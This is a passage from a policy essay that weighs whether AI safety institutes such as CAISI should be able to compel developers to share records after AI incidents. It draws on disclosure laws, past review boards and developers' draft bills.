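The argument for letting the institutes compel companies to cooperate is that an investigator shouldn't need permission from the company it is investigating. The argument against it is that developers show the institutes unreleased models partly because the institutes can't use what they see against the developers. If CAISI could later subpoena a developer, the developer might be less willing to hand over a model with its safeguards off in the first place.

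METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that relying on a developer's consent leaves gaps in what investigators see, even when the developer is fairly cooperative. It is weaker evidence that a subpoena would have filled those gaps. OpenAI supplied most of the missing transcripts when the reviewers asked, and a subpoena doesn't help much when neither side realises what is missing. Legal compulsion matters most when a developer refuses to cooperate. No developer is publicly known to have refused an outside AI incident investigator, but very few investigators have asked.

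An investigation can also succeed without compulsory powers. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, had no subpoena power, but *Congress moves at tech pace* credits the board's 2024 report on an intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange email software with real analysis of root causes and with changing behaviour afterwards. Microsoft is a large supplier to the US government and had good reasons to cooperate, so the case may not be much of a guide to how a developer with less to lose would behave. The board ended because it had no statute behind it, not because it lacked subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo in January 2025, while it was investigating another breach.

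Legal duties to disclose can also produce very little information. California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. Bullock reports that xAI complies with a bare-bones document that describes its practices only in general terms. An investigator with the power to demand "relevant information" could get equally vague answers. The law would have to specify what developers must hand over, including full transcripts, the exact version of the model, its original instructions and the alerts that staff saw.

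The fear that developers would stop sharing is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. METR's worry about future invitations shows that reviewers feel pressure, but it doesn't show that developers would stop sharing. The Washington Examiner reports industry objections to the audits and data-sharing in the Great American AI Act. These objections are also weak evidence, because companies often object to rules that they later accept.

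But there is some evidence that developers will keep sharing models with one agency after the law makes them report incidents to another. The EU's reporting duty for the most powerful models took effect in August 2025 and California's law at the start of 2026, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI still signed new or renegotiated testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. These agreements don't show what developers would do if the agency testing their models could also subpoena them.

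Voluntary testing hasn't protected developers from compulsion. In June 2026, days after CAISI had apparently tested Fable 5, the government used export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw it. Bullock criticises the government for relying on improvised and possibly questionable legal authority, and for giving the company no due process. A developer deciding whether to share its next model has more reason to fear that precedent than a narrow law specifying when an investigator may demand records and who may see them.

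Some developers already accept a duty to report incidents. Anthropic's draft federal bill would make the largest developers report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). OpenAI's blueprint also calls for incident reports. Anthropic is much more cautious about letting the government suspend a model. Under its draft, only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge. The company has an obvious interest in that limit, but the draft suggests that developers would object less to reporting incidents to an investigator than to letting it suspend their models.

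A government could therefore start by requiring developers to report incidents and preserve evidence, since these duties put little burden on an honest developer and can't wait for negotiations. A power to demand records, model access and interviews could apply only after a reportable incident, and the law could bar regulators from using what staff say in those interviews. An institute with that power would also need to keep the evidence away from the people who test the developer's next model, as the separate unit discussed earlier would. Apollo's proposed regime includes most of these access powers but combines them with the power to give orders.

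CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. If it gained a subpoena power, the effect on testing would be fairly easy to track. CAISI could publish how many unreleased models it received each year, how long before release they arrived, and how many came with their safeguards off. A sharp fall in these figures across several developers would be good evidence that the subpoena power had damaged testing. If only the company under investigation stopped sharing models, the damage would be much smaller, and Congress could respond by requiring access for testing as well.
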